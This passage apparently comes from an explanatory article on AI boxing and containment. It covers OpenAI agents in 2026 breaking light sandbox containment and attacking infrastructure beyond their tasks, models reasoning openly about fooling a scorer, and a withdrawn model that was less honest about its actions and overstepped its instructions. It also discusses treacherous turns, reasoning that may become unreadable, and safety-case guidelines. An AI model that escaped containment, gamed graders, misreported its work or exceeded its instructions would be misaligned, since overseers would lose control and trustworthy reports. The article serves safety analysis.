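None of these systems was a superintelligence. Their failures are worrying because stronger systems will be harder to contain, but for the same reason they are limited evidence about boxing. In July OpenAI was using virtual machines and network rules, roughly what the 2017 guidelines called light containment, for models it had chosen partly for their skill at hacking. Babcock and colleagues had doubted that light containment would hold a self-improving system, and it failed against weaker ones. OpenAI had not tried heavy containment, such as encrypted computation or limiting a system's output to a few yes-or-no answers, but an agent that has to write and run software for hours couldn't work under those limits.

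The records also bear on Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a clever AI behaves well until nobody can stop it. The July agents practised deception badly. OpenAI found that the models wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to fool the scorer. This fits the reply that early systems will slip before they learn to hide their goals. Turchin had similarly placed an observer who reads the AI's thoughts ahead of the box. OpenAI's decision in September to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra also fits, because the company was using tests to reject a system. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to go beyond its instructions.

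Models' reasoning may not stay readable. If training penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave things out. A 30-minute alert is fast enough for agents that took days to carry out an attack, but half an hour would last about 57 years for Vinge's prisoner, who thinks a million times faster than his guards.

OpenAI's follow-up tests support those who wanted researchers to work on motives. In a new test of how often a model attacks infrastructure beyond its task, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for its public ChatGPT service. The July tests had used much simpler instructions. The result comes from OpenAI and covers one kind of task. If it holds up, a simple change to how people direct the agents could have prevented more harm than many improvements to the sandbox. Developers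 still need the container when they test what a model would do without such instructions.

### Containment in safety cases

On 28 September, eight days after the second breach, OpenAI published guidelines for continuing to train its most advanced models. The guidelines borrow the idea of a safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applies the requirement earlier, calling for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The July attack gave a reason to start before deployment, since the model that caused most of the damage was never going to be deployed. OpenAI calls full safety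 cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

The guidelines have three parts, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises as follows:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should remove faulty tasks and penalise models that exploit the test environment. The automatic graders should not see a model's reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to hide its plans from the monitors.
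- **Containment.** Developers should repeatedly attack the sandboxes, the surrounding infrastructure and every service the model could touch, using versions of the models they are training.
- **Monitoring.** Developers should store the agents' records so that nobody can alter them later, and should set up alarms that can pause a run automatically.

Much of this repeats the 2016 container requirements, which also included protected records and tripwires the AI can't remove. OpenAI adds that developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and stop further training if the rate reaches a set level. This responds to Bostrom's point that good behaviour under observation proves little.

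The guidelines also call for several senior managers to review each safety case, with any one of them able to veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. An AI or an eager research team would then have to get past all of them. As with several guards on an AI box, this helps only to the extent that the reviewers judge independently, and they would all work for the same company and read the same documents. Mowshowitz wasn't sure the plan would be enough but thought that, fully implemented, it would be "miles ahead" of current practice.

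The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out a wider plan and states that the Hugging Face incident showed "why we should not rely on sandboxing alone". During training, when the company is least sure of a model's goals, it depends mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. Alignment and other controls matter more as the model is released, first to employees and then to the public, and the model must pass a safety review before each stage. The plan resembles Suleyman's order in putting containment first, but within the life of a single model. Like Chalmers's plan to open his virtual worlds in stages, it removes barriers as trust grows, so it depends on what the developer can learn about a model while it is still confined.

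At about the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to a Greek report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it became far more capable than people could understand. Under their proposal, developers would agree on thresholds, prove that they had adequate safeguards before crossing one, and raise the limit as safety techniques improved. This would extend Bostrom's idea of stunting to the whole industry. It would also address competition, which Sotala and Yampolskiy had thought would keep many developers from boxing their systems, because common rules would keep careful developers from being put at a disadvantage.

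Agreeing on a measure will be difficult. OpenAI suggested starting from perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that the measure doesn't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI published its own figures, but outsiders can't verify them. The proposal doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.
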